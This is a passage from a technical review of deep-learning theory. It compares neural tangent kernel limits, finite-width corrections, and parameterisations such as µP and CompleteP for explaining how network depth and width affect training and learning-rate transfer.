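| tanh, GELU, SiLU | Contains all polynomials but only infinitely smooth functions |

With the activation u², for example, the kernel can learn polynomials of degree up to 2 at depth 2, degree 4 at depth 3 and degree 8 at depth 4. Depth then adds capacity even in the kernel regime, so a faster curve could again reflect either optimisation or capacity. For smooth activations such as tanh, the theorem bounds the kernel's function space from both sides but does not show that it is the same at every depth.

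Leaving out convolution is a bigger limitation than working on the sphere. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, developed a way to find the decay rates on more general domains, for networks of different depths and activations. But Bietti and Bach point out that their own result does not rule out a benefit of depth in convolutional kernels.

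Even where the equality holds, comparing depths in the kernel limit controls for less than comparing linear networks does, because finite ReLU networks of different depths still have different function classes. The kernel limit removes the representational advantage of depth because training reaches only functions that small weight changes can produce. Bietti and Bach took their theorem as evidence that kernels are an unsatisfactory model of depth in fully connected networks.

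### Very deep networks: ordered, critical and chaotic

An RKHS describes what happens at high frequencies with unlimited data, but it is of little use for describing a very deep network on a particular training set. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) studies that case by tracking how the kernel matrix of infinitely wide networks with tanh-like activations changes as depth L increases.

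The outcome depends on χ, the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical signals. χ depends on the variances of the initial weights and biases. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and all inputs end up with nearly the same representation. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase and even similar inputs become dissimilar. The boundary, χ = 1, is called the critical line.

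| Phase | Condition number with m examples | Average prediction on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ < 1 | Grows roughly as 1/(L χᴸ) | Keeps depending on the data |
| Critical, χ = 1 | Settles at (m + 2)/2 | Shrinks as 1/L |
| Chaotic, χ > 1 | Falls to 1 | Shrinks exponentially with L |

The last column gives averages over random starting weights, assuming the labels have mean zero. A prediction that has shrunk to zero everywhere carries no information about the input.

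In the ordered phase, every entry of the kernel matrix approaches the same value, so the network can shift all its outputs together but can hardly make them differ. At χ = 0.9, the formula in the table implies that the condition number grows about 900-fold between depth 20 and depth 100. In the chaotic phase, the diagonal entries grow exponentially while the others stay bounded, so the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity. Training is then as well conditioned as it can be, but fitting one input has almost no effect on the network's output for any other.

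On the critical line, the off-diagonal entries tend to a third of the diagonal ones as depth grows. With the diagonal scaled to 1, the limiting matrix for m examples has one eigenvalue of 1 + (m − 1)/3 and m − 1 eigenvalues of 2/3, so its condition number is (m + 2)/2, or 501 for 1,000 examples. For ReLU networks with the usual scaling, the off-diagonal entries tend to a quarter and the condition number to (m + 3)/3. With two examples this is 5/3, so both ratio columns in the earlier table tend to its inverse, 0.6. The ratio for the orthogonal pair falls to about 0.52 near depth 12 and then rises slowly towards 0.6.

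The phase also determines how the largest stable learning rate changes with depth. This rate is proportional to 1/λmax, so it stays roughly constant in the ordered phase, falls as 1/L on the critical line, and falls exponentially in the chaotic phase. Xiao and colleagues trained fully connected networks of depth 10 with different weight variances, and the learning rate at which training broke down varied with the largest eigenvalue as predicted.

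They then tested the trade-off by training 400 configurations of finite convolutional networks without pooling, combining 20 weight variances with 20 depths, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each network's learning rate was proportional to its own theoretical limit. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy got worse with depth, but the networks that did train generalised better. The depths at which training or generalisation failed followed the predicted scales. In these experiments, fitting the training data quickly and completely therefore did not indicate a better network.

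Global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over all positions in the image, raises the condition number on the critical line to (sm + 2)/2 for m images of s positions each. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this with 12 images of 36 positions each, for which the condition number is 7 without pooling and 217 with it. In the kernels they computed for CIFAR-10, the version without pooling generalised much better in a region of the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, pooling modestly increased the depth at which networks could still generalise.

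Shortcut connections, by contrast, did not alter how the condition number changes with depth in their ReLU analysis. If this also holds for ordinary networks, better conditioning of the infinite-width kernel cannot explain why shortcuts improved the 34-layer network of He and colleagues.

### Keeping the deep limit informative

Dividing a ReLU network's kernel by its diagonal gives each input a value of 1 with itself. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) proves that the value for any two different inputs on the sphere tends to ¼ as depth grows, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/L. In the limit, any new input therefore has a value of ¼ with every training example. Solving the kernel equations for m examples shows that the average predictions for all new inputs collapse to the mean training label times m/(m + 3).

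This argument assumes that depth goes to infinity while the data set stays fixed, and that training time is unlimited. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that neither assumption matches practice, where data sets are much larger than depths and training stops early. They instead let the depth and stopping time depend on the number of examples.

Stopping training at a finite time limits the effect of small eigenvalues. As a data set on a fixed sphere grows, some examples come very close together, and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix falls towards zero. Training until the data are fitted exactly multiplies the error component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1/λ, which can make predictions elsewhere very large when λ is small. Stopping at time t replaces 1/λ with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which is close to t when λt is small. This prevents very large predictions if t is small compared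 with one over the smallest eigenvalue.

The kernel can distinguish inputs only if the network is not too deep. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that it can do so as long as the depth L is at most of the order of 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the cosine between the representations of the closest pair of examples after one hidden layer. Larger data sets contain closer pairs, so the bound allows deeper networks for them.

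This allowance can be very small, however, when the data are unstructured and high-dimensional. For about a billion random points on a sphere in 128 dimensions, St-Arnaud and colleagues calculate that 1/√(1 − ρ) is at most about 1.37. Their calculation treats a bound on the angle between two points as a bound on one minus its cosine, and correcting this raises the figure to about 2.2. A thousand times more data would raise it by only about a tenth. The result gives only an order of magnitude, so a depth of 2.2 is not a strict limit. In their simulations with 128 dimensions, a depth of 5 was enough to stabilise the smallest eigenvalue for large data sets.

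Their experiments on random points and MNIST show that the size of the learned part of the prediction stays under control when depth and stopping time follow these rules. They measured norms, eigenvalues and convergence rates instead of test accuracy, so the experiments support the claim that a deep kernel can remain stable and sensitive to its input, but not the claim that extra depth improves predictions.

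## How finite networks depart from the kernel limit

The infinite-width analysis assumes a fixed kernel, but a finite network's kernel varies between initialisations and changes during training. Both effects grow with depth, so the limit is less accurate for the deeper of two networks of equal width.

### The starting kernel is random

As in deep linear networks, each layer multiplies a signal's squared length by a random factor with mean 1. For a ReLU layer of width n, this factor is the average of n independent terms 2 · ReLU(g)², where g is a standard Gaussian. Each term has variance 5, so the factor has a mean square of 1 + 5/n. Over d layers, the mean square of the combined factor becomes

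(1 + 5/n)ᵈ ≈ e^(5d/n)

The kernel value Θ(x, x) is a sum over layers. A layer's weights contribute the squared length of the signal entering the layer times the squared length of the gradient coming back to it from the output. Each term in the sum is therefore a product with one random factor from nearly every layer of the network.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network with d layers of width n follows the same law:

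mean of Θ(x, x)² ÷ (mean of Θ(x, x))² ≃ exp(5d/n)

The sign ≃ means equal up to constant factors that do not depend on d or n. If every initialisation gave the same kernel, the ratio on the left would be 1. Width and depth enter the exponential only through d/n, so adding layers at a fixed width takes a network further from the limit.

The unknown constants mean that this formula gives the growth of the ratio but not its value. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact value when depth and width both go to infinity with r = d/n held fixed. If the network has far fewer inputs than hidden units per layer, it is

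e^(5r)/(2r) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/(4r)]

The last column of the table uses this value to give the standard deviation of Θ(x, x) across initialisations as a multiple of its mean.

| Depth | Width | exp(5d/n) | Exact limiting ratio | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 148 | 56 | 7.4 |

The exact values are smaller than the exponential because the contributions of distant layers are only partly correlated, so summing them averages out some of the randomness. The standard deviation exceeds the mean once the depth reaches about 0.185 times the width, or roughly one layer for every five units. If the network has as many inputs as hidden units per layer, the ratio in the last row drops from 56 to 23. Seleznova and Kutyniok sampled 500 initialisations for each of many networks with widths of 100,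 200 and 500, and their theory matched the samples well.

The order in which depth and width grow therefore matters. The results for very deep networks in the previous section take width to infinity first, so d/n is already zero when depth starts to increase. If depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. Measured by d/n, a network of depth 3 and width 100 is closer to the kernel limit than one of depth 1,000 and width 10,000. Hanin and Nica note that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep, but their theorem covers only fully connected networks.

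### The kernel moves during training

The kernel depends on the weights, so the chain rule gives its rate of change under gradient flow, just as it does for the outputs:

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = − Σᵢ O(x, x′, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with O(x, x′, x″) = ∇Θ(x, x′) · ∇f(x″)

At fixed depth in the NTK parameterisation, O shrinks as 1/n, so the kernel stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. At finite width O also changes, at a rate set by another quantity of the same kind, which changes in turn, and this produces an infinite sequence of equations. Finite-width theories keep only the first few.

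Hanin and Nica calculated the kernel's average change in the first training step, for squared loss and a single training example. Relative to the kernel's mean, and per unit of learning rate, it is

≃ d²/(n · n₀) · exp(5d/n)

where n₀ is the number of inputs. Going from 3 to 30 layers at width 1,000 multiplies this expression by about 114. Even with learning rates reduced in proportion to 1/d, to match the largest stable rate, the deeper network's kernel would move about 11 times as far. Hanin and Nica say it is unclear whether the same scaling holds for larger batches. They also conjecture that networks with a small but non-zero d/n can train stably while their kernels adapt to the data.

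The results above assume critical initialisation. Seleznova and Kutyniok also studied the ordered phase (smaller starting weights) and the chaotic phase (larger ones). In the chaotic phase, the kernel's relative change in the first training step goes to infinity as depth and width grow together at a constant learning rate. In the ordered phase it goes to zero, and the starting kernel becomes deterministic, with nearly all of it coming from the biases in the last few layers. Since deep kernels in the ordered phase are also badly conditioned, the deep networks that the limit describes best are among the hardest to train.

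Even in the ordered phase, the theorem covers only one step of plain gradient descent. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks of depth 20 and width 300 on MNIST with the Adam optimiser, and the kernel changed noticeably over the whole run in all three phases. Its values tended to become larger for pairs of digits from the same class.

### First-order corrections

Another way to deal with finite width is to start from the infinite-width answer and add corrections in powers of 1/n. The algebra is laborious, and Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, simplify it with diagrams that physicists use to keep track of small departures from a Gaussian distribution. They write the mean kernel as

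mean of Θ = Θ∞ + Θ₁/n + …

and derive a layer-by-layer recursion for Θ₁. They then compared the corrected kernel with the average over 100,000 randomly initialised networks with the smooth activation function GeLU. At the fourth layer, for two different inputs, the corrected value agreed closely with the samples from a width of about 20. The paper also derives recursions for the quantities that drive the kernel's movement, such as O, but its numerical tests concern networks at initialisation.

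For ReLU, Guillen and colleagues prove that the mean of Θ(x, x) over initialisations has no correction at any order in 1/n. Individual finite networks can still be far from this mean. At depth 100 and width 100, the standard deviation of Θ(x, x) is about seven times its mean. The mean of Θ(x, x′) for two different inputs does need corrections, and these entries help to determine how well conditioned the kernel is.

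They also prove that under critical initialisation no single correction grows exponentially with depth. This is consistent with the factor exp(5d/n), because the exponential is a sum of powers, 1 + 5d/n + 12.5(d/n)² + …, each of which grows only as a power of depth. The expansion is therefore useful when d/n is small, but it needs more terms as the network gets deeper.

### How trained networks compare with their kernels

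*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary finite networks on CIFAR-10 with exact infinite-width kernels and with linearised networks, which keep the finite network's starting kernel fixed. The fully connected networks had 3 layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had 8 layers of 512 channels, with or without global average pooling. The table gives test accuracy for networks trained at a small learning rate without weight decay.

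| Architecture | Trained network | Linearised network | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48% | 43% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57% | 52% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80% | about 70% | 77% |

The kernel scored higher in two of the three cases, but this does not show that a frozen kernel learns better. Even an infinitely wide network starts with random outputs, and some of that randomness survives training, whereas the kernel's score comes from the average prediction over all initialisations. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of several fully connected networks, accuracy rose to about 58 per cent, matching the kernel. Subtracting a single network's initial outputs from its predictions alone raised its accuracy to 53 per cent and made it train faster. For pooled convolutional networks, averaging raised accuracy above 84 per cent, well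 beyond the kernel.

The pooled networks also provide a direct test of what the kernel predicts about optimisation. On CIFAR-10, pooling worsens the starting kernel's conditioning by a factor of 1,024. As this predicts, the linearised network trained extremely slowly, and its training accuracy was still below 90 per cent after more than 10 million steps. The ordinary network started with the same weights and kernel but fitted the training data almost perfectly, so its kernel must have changed to one that made the task much easier.

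Large learning rates and weight decay widened the differences between networks and kernels. A linearised network diverges if the learning rate exceeds a critical value, but an ordinary network can avoid this by moving to a region of lower curvature. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while the corresponding penalty for a kernel pulls them towards their initial values.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and measured how much the kernel changed direction, ignoring changes in its overall size. It changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs and then at a slower, steady rate. They also stopped ordinary training at various points, froze the kernel and continued with linearised training. Freezing after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times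 lower than freezing at the start, and freezing somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 matched the performance of the fully trained network. The early advantage of ordinary training persisted at very low learning rates, so large steps were not its only cause.

A fixed kernel also makes poorer use of extra data, according to Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, using the NTK parameterisation so that the network and its kernels would coincide at infinite width. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples:

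| Model | Exponent | Reduction in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 2.0-fold |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 1.6-fold |
| Finite network's starting kernel | 0.185 | 1.5-fold |

Changing the network's width from 16 to 1,024 channels hardly affected its exponent (0.276 and 0.279), so even the widest version was far from the limit. With a fixed set of 4,000 examples, though, accuracy first improved with width and then fell towards the kernel's accuracy. Vyas and colleagues point out that the kernel equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually much smaller.

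They dispute Fort and colleagues' finding that the kernel's progress slows after a few epochs. On logarithmic axes, the error of a model built from the current kernel stayed flat for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, and then fell at a constant rate for most of training. They consider the two sets of measurements compatible and attribute the apparent slowdown to the choice of axes. Either way, no kernel frozen at the start describes the whole run. They also found that the next quantities in the chain of equations change significantly, which is a problem for theories that let the kernel change but hold those quantities fixed.

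More recent work has looked for the width at which the kernel regime begins. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernel's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues, which sets the overall speed of learning) and its effective rank (roughly, the number of error patterns the network learns at an appreciable rate). They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged every result over 20 networks. Widening the network raised both the starting trace and the effective rank. Adding data to a small network did not change the starting trace and lowered the effective rank. Test loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 in both cases, so the loss curves did not show that the effective rank had moved in opposite directions.

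In experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues, networks learned features only up to a width less than a tenth of that of a typical large language model. This does not imply that language models are in the kernel regime, because the experiments used a standard initialisation that leads to the kernel limit and varied width on small fixed data sets, where the limit sets in earliest according to Vyas and colleagues. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates preserve feature learning at any width. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, found that the kernel's predictions, including faster optimisation, failed across several domains for wide architectures used in practice.

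### Whether the last hidden layer stands still

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the usual description of the kernel limit, in which hidden representations do not change, is too simple. Each unit's movement may vanish as the width grows while the movement of the whole layer does not. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a sample of text and measured how far the last hidden layer ended up from its starting value:

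| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the whole layer | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Largest movement of a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They also prove that the inner product between the layer's responses to two inputs changes during training, even at infinite width.

The theoretical point is right, but it follows from the standard picture. In the limit, each of n units moves by about 1/√n, so the squared movements add up to a finite number. The next layer, however, depends on the inner product divided by n. The inner product starts at order n and changes by order 1, so the change disappears after the division. The proof by St-Arnaud and colleagues divides the starting inner product by n but not the changes, which makes them look comparable in size.

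The experiment does not show the limiting behaviour either. Tripling the width should have reduced the largest movement of a single unit by about 40 per cent, apart from slowly varying factors, but that movement rose by 44 per cent. Their account has the same limiting kernel and the same formula for the trained network's predictions as the standard one, so the comparison between depths does not change. Their argument is a good reason to avoid saying that nothing moves in the kernel regime, but not a reason to expect useful new features there.

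### What a kernel ranking of depths can predict

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, notes that researchers still use the limit to compare architectures. For real networks, a ranking of depths obtained this way mainly predicts how they compare early in training. In the experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the network and its starting kernel behaved alike for about half an epoch. The prediction can hold for longer if every network is much wider than it is deep, the data set is small compared with the width, and the learning rate is low.

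Outside these conditions, the forecast is biased as well as noisy. At a fixed width, a deeper network's kernel varies more between initialisations and moves further in the first training step. In the earlier example, the limit gave depth 10 better conditioning than depth 2 on nearly parallel inputs. At width 100, however, a depth-10 network's kernel values would have a standard deviation of about two thirds of their mean. Some of this spread rescales the whole kernel, which acts like a change of learning rate, but the rest could alter the conditioning, so a test would need several initialisations of each network.

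A prediction that a network will train slowly is especially unreliable, because the kernel can improve during training. The pooled convolutional network is the clearest example, since its initial kernel implied that optimisation would fail, yet the network trained successfully. Explaining why one real network trains faster than another would require measuring both networks' kernels during training, and those kernels depend on the learned features as well as the architecture.

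## Infinite-width limits with feature learning, and comparable learning rates

In the kernel limit, a network's features stay fixed during training because of how the initial weights and the learning rate scale with the width n, not because of width alone. Under another scaling, the same architecture has a different infinite-width limit, in which the hidden layers keep learning features. The scaling also determines how large a learning rate each network can use, so it affects every comparison between widths or depths.

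### Two limits for one architecture

The kernel-limit version of the earlier network with one hidden layer is f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), trained at a learning rate η that does not depend on n. Each unit moves by only about 1/√n.

If we replace 1/√n with 1/n and multiply the learning rate by n, the gradient for each wⱼ is of order 1/n, but the larger rate cancels this, so each unit moves by an amount that does not shrink with width. Each of the n units shifts the output by about 1/n, so the output still changes by a finite amount.

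Both versions have the same function class and start with the same kernel once the learning rate is included, since 1/n² times a learning rate of n equals the earlier 1/n. But the 1/√n version starts with a random output of order 1 and its kernel stays fixed during training, while the 1/n version starts with an output close to zero and its kernel changes.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, placed both versions in a larger family, where separate powers of n set each layer's weight multiplier, the initial size of its weights, and the learning rate. Many of these settings are equivalent, because a multiplier on a layer has the same effect as a change in its initial weights and learning rate. The table therefore includes the multipliers in the weights and effective learning rates, and shows how both scale with n in a network with at least two hidden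 layers, trained by plain gradient descent.

| Parameterisation | Starting weights: input, hidden, output | Learning rates: input, hidden, output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, at its largest stable rate | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1/n, 1/n, 1/n |
| NTK | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1/n, 1/n |
| µP | 1, 1/√n, 1/n | n, 1, 1/n |

Yang and Hu derived µP by making the updates in every layer as large as possible without causing training to diverge. Compared with the NTK parameterisation, µP makes the output weights smaller by a factor of √n and raises the learning rates of all earlier layers by a factor of n. The smaller output weights reduce the gradients reaching earlier layers, but the larger learning rates more than compensate.

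Yang and Hu then proved that the infinite-width limit of a parameterisation either learns features or follows the kernel equation, but never both. The result excludes parameterisations under which the activations or outputs grow without bound, or the function never changes. The type of limit depends on an exponent r, where the change in the last hidden layer scales as n^(−r). The limit learns features if r is 0, as in µP, and is a kernel limit if r is positive, as in the standard and NTK parameterisations, where r is ½.

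The proof covers networks that use tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU and are trained for a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. A linear network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer is trained, both learns features and follows kernel gradient descent, so the result is not true by definition. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers, where a nonlinear version of the kernel limit replaces the ordinary one.

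One consequence is that the kernel equation with added higher-order terms, which the previous section used to describe finite networks, is not the infinite-width limit of any parameterisation in the family. Yang and Hu also computed the µP limit exactly for two tasks that depend on learned features, word embeddings and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The µP limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they became wider.

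### The same learning rate is a different treatment at each width

A simplified example shows how using the same learning rate at different widths can mislead. Suppose we train only the output layer of a network in the standard parameterisation, on a single example with loss ½(f − y)². If the n activations of the last hidden layer have a mean square of 1, their squares sum to n, so a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηn.

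After one step at η = 0.001, a network of width 256 still has 74 per cent of its initial error. A network of width 1,024 has almost none, and one of width 4,096 overshoots, which triples its error. Someone comparing the three might conclude that 1,024 is the best width, but at η = 0.00025 the best width would appear to be 4,096.

Yang and Hu found this pattern in ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss. The largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under the standard parameterisation and did not change with width under µP.

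Under the NTK parameterisation, networks of every width remain stable at a shared learning rate, but the amount of feature learning falls as 1/√n, where n is the width. Comparing widths at a shared rate therefore also compares different amounts of feature learning.

### A case that theory can solve

Bordelon and Pehlevan studied this effect in deep linear networks. They derived the loss curves from random starting weights as the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples grow in fixed proportion. Their networks have one output, so the width does not affect the function class.

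A parameter γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. It does not depend on the width n under µP, but falls as 1/√n under the NTK parameterisation. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the best learning rate rises with width under the NTK parameterisation, because a larger rate compensates for weaker feature learning. Wider networks can therefore train more slowly at a fixed rate. Under µP, the best rate stays nearly the same and wider networks train faster.

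So whether width speeds up training depends on the parameterisation, even when width adds no capacity. Part of the reason is that their formula for the loss contains a term for the randomness caused by limited width. This term is proportional to 1/(νγ₀²), where ν is the width divided by the number of inputs. Under µP this factor shrinks as networks widen, but under the NTK parameterisation γ₀² falls as fast as ν rises, so the factor stays constant.

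They also studied depth, using residual networks in which each layer applies a random linear map to the signal, multiplies the result by β, and adds it to the signal. With β = 1, a layer roughly doubles the signal's squared length, so 32 layers multiply it by about four billion. With β = 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, the growth factor over the whole network is (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds 2.72. In their experiments, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude with depth when β was 1, but hardly changed when β was proportional to 1/√L. With that scaling, training also approaches a well-defined limit as depth goes to infinity.

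### A proof that the best rate settles down

Practitioners use µP for learning-rate transfer, which means tuning a learning rate on a narrow network and then applying it to a wide one. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that this works for linear networks of any depth. The paper defines the best rate as the one that gives the lowest training loss after t steps, and shows that under µP this rate converges to a positive constant as width grows. For t > 1, the proof assumes that the limiting loss has a single best rate.

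The calculation for one step is short. The network's output after a step is a polynomial in η, because each trained matrix changes in proportion to η. Under µP, the starting output and every term above the first power vanish as the width grows. For one example with input x of d numbers and target y, what remains is

f = η · L · y · ‖x‖²/d

where L is the number of trained matrices. The loss is lowest when f = y, so the best rate is d/(L‖x‖²). Under the standard parameterisation the best rate tends to zero instead, and under the NTK parameterisation it grows without bound, in agreement with Bordelon and Pehlevan.

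In this formula, the best rate also depends on depth. If ‖x‖² = d, it is 1/3 with three trained matrices and 1/27 with twenty-seven. Using the rate of 1/3 in the deeper network would produce an output of 9y after one step, and a loss 64 times its starting value. µP alone therefore does not make the rate transfer across depth as it does across width.

Hayou's theorem covers full-batch gradient descent with the input and output layers fixed at their initial values. In further experiments, learning rates also transferred across width for ReLU networks trained with Adam. The range of nearly optimal rates grew as training went on, so a mismatched learning rate probably matters most in short runs.

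### The standard parameterisation under cross-entropy

Yang and Hu's classification implies that wide networks in the standard parameterisation need learning rates of order 1/n, where n is the width, and stop learning features at such rates. Yet engineers train these networks at much higher rates, and the networks do learn features. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the discrepancy to the loss function.

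With squared loss, the gradient at the output is f − y, which grows with the output, so an overshoot leads to a larger one. Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy, which converts the outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right answer. Its gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, so no entry can exceed 1 in size. The outputs can therefore become very large without destabilising the rest of the network.

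Haas and colleagues considered rates proportional to n^(−α) in networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by plain gradient descent with cross-entropy:

| Exponent α | Outputs as width grows | Hidden layers as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Stay bounded | Stop learning features |
| Between ½ and 1 | Diverge | Stable, but learn less and less |
| Exactly ½ | Diverge | Learn features at every width |
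| Below ½ | Diverge | Diverge |

The standard parameterisation also has a feature-learning limit, at learning rates proportional to 1/√n. Yang and Hu's theorem does not contradict this, because it excludes any parameterisation whose outputs diverge. Unlike in the µP limit, the first layer stops learning features as the width grows.

Experiments with fully connected networks and small language models trained by plain gradient descent broadly matched the theory. The largest stable learning rate fell with width n roughly as 1/√n under cross-entropy and, in the fully connected networks, as 1/n under squared loss. Going from width 1,024 to 4,096 therefore means halving the rate under cross-entropy and quartering it under squared loss. Adam needs different exponents, which in transformers depended on whether the normalisation layers had trainable weights.

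### Depth in transformers

Language models use transformers, stacks of residual blocks that alternate between attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and small feed-forward networks. To make learning rates transfer across depths, researchers multiply each block's output by L^(−α), with α between ½ and 1. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the table above.) Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1 and call this parameterisation CompleteP.

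Their argument uses a toy block with two single-number weights, h ← h + L^(−α) w₂w₁h. For L blocks to change the signal by a finite amount, each must contribute about 1/L per step. Changing one weight by Δ contributes L^(−α)Δ, so Δ must be of order L^(α−1). Changing both weights adds a joint effect of L^(−α)Δ², which is L^(α−1) times the individual effects. With α = ½, this ratio is 0.5 for 4 blocks and 0.1 for 100, so each block of a very deep network trains almost like a linear model in its own weights, which is another form of the kernel regime. With α = 1, the ratio does not change with depth.

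Dey and colleagues trained transformers of 2 to 128 layers with AdamW. The best learning rate stayed the same at every depth only under CompleteP. They then traded width for depth while keeping the number of parameters roughly constant. They tuned the hyperparameters on a 2-layer network and transferred them using each parameterisation's rules. The table gives the loss on held-out text for models with about 1.5 billion parameters, excluding word embeddings.

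| Parameterisation | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP, no depth scaling | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| α = ½ | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| α = 1 (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

A block's weights can absorb a constant multiplier, so the networks in each column have the same function class. The gap of 0.056 in held-out loss between µP and CompleteP at 179 layers is therefore mainly due to optimisation, although generalisation also has some effect. Switching from µP to CompleteP removed nearly half of the apparent increase in loss from extreme depth.

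CompleteP also widened the range of width-to-depth ratios that looked efficient. The loss stayed within 1 per cent of the best for ratios down to 38.7 under µP and down to 11.8 under CompleteP. The best ratio was about the same under both, at roughly 60 or less, so the correction made deep networks more competitive but not the best. Dey and colleagues point out that an influential 2020 study, which found a ratio of around 100 to be best, used the standard parameterisation and so put its deeper models at a disadvantage. Their own comparison measures how much worse the loss gets when settings are transferred without retuning. A µP network tuned separately at 179 layers might have closed part of the gap.

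The case for α = 1 over α = ½ is less settled. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that learning rates transferred across depth with both values, and their largest model did slightly better with ½. They corrected the scaling of ε, a small constant that stops AdamW from dividing by zero, and noted that the code released by Dey and colleagues had not followed the rule for ε in their own paper. This may explain the disagreement, but they did not show that it does.

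The Complete(d)P parameterisation also covers batch size and training length. The learning rate is proportional to the square root of the batch size and, at a fixed batch size, inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data. Larger models usually train on more text, so a rule that handles only width and depth, even perfectly, can leave one of the shapes being compared with the wrong learning rate.

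They also tuned separate settings for 13 types of component. With a single set of settings for the whole network, a small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. The separate settings transferred to a run with about 600 times the computation and still sped up training 1.32-fold. The best single learning rate for an architecture is therefore a compromise between components, which may suit some depths and widths better than others.

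### A power law for depth

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for one depth rule for convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. They define effective depth as the number of units that act one after another. A plain layer or a residual block counts as one unit, and a transformer block counts as two because it contains an attention step and a feed-forward step.

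They chose the learning rate at which the first training step changes the hidden signals by a fixed amount, averaged over the units, and proved that this rate scales as the effective depth to the power −3/2. Doubling the depth therefore means dividing the rate by about 2.8. Because the change in the signals is proportional to the rate, the mean squared change at a shared rate grows as the cube of the depth.

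To test the rule, they searched 80 learning rates at each depth on three image data sets and kept the rate with the lowest training loss after one epoch. The fitted exponents ranged from −1.18 to −1.57, with a mean of −1.38. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam changed the exponent from −1.34 to −1.21 for convolutional networks and from −1.44 to −1.27 for residual ones. When they tuned a vision transformer at one depth and used the rule to predict the best rate at others, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.14. Using the tuned rate unchanged at the other depths was off by a factor of about 2.1.

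These results seem to contradict Bordelon and Pehlevan, whose best learning rate hardly changed with depth once they scaled the residual branches by 1/√L. Much of the difference comes from where the factor is applied. Bordelon and Pehlevan multiply the branch's output by 1/√L throughout training, which shrinks both the gradient and the effect of each weight change, and so divides the effective rate by L. Wu and colleagues scale the initial weights by the same factor, which leaves the effective rate unchanged. A constant rate in Bordelon and Pehlevan's scheme therefore corresponds to a rate proportional to 1/L in Wu and colleagues' scheme. The remaining factor of √L may come from differences in activations, output scaling or definitions of the best rate.

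The exponent therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not on depth alone. Under CompleteP with AdamW, for example, the learning rate of the hidden weights needs no adjustment for depth. The evidence for −3/2 also comes from early training on images, so it is a poor guide to the exact rate for a long language-model run.

### A closer look at The Depth Delusion

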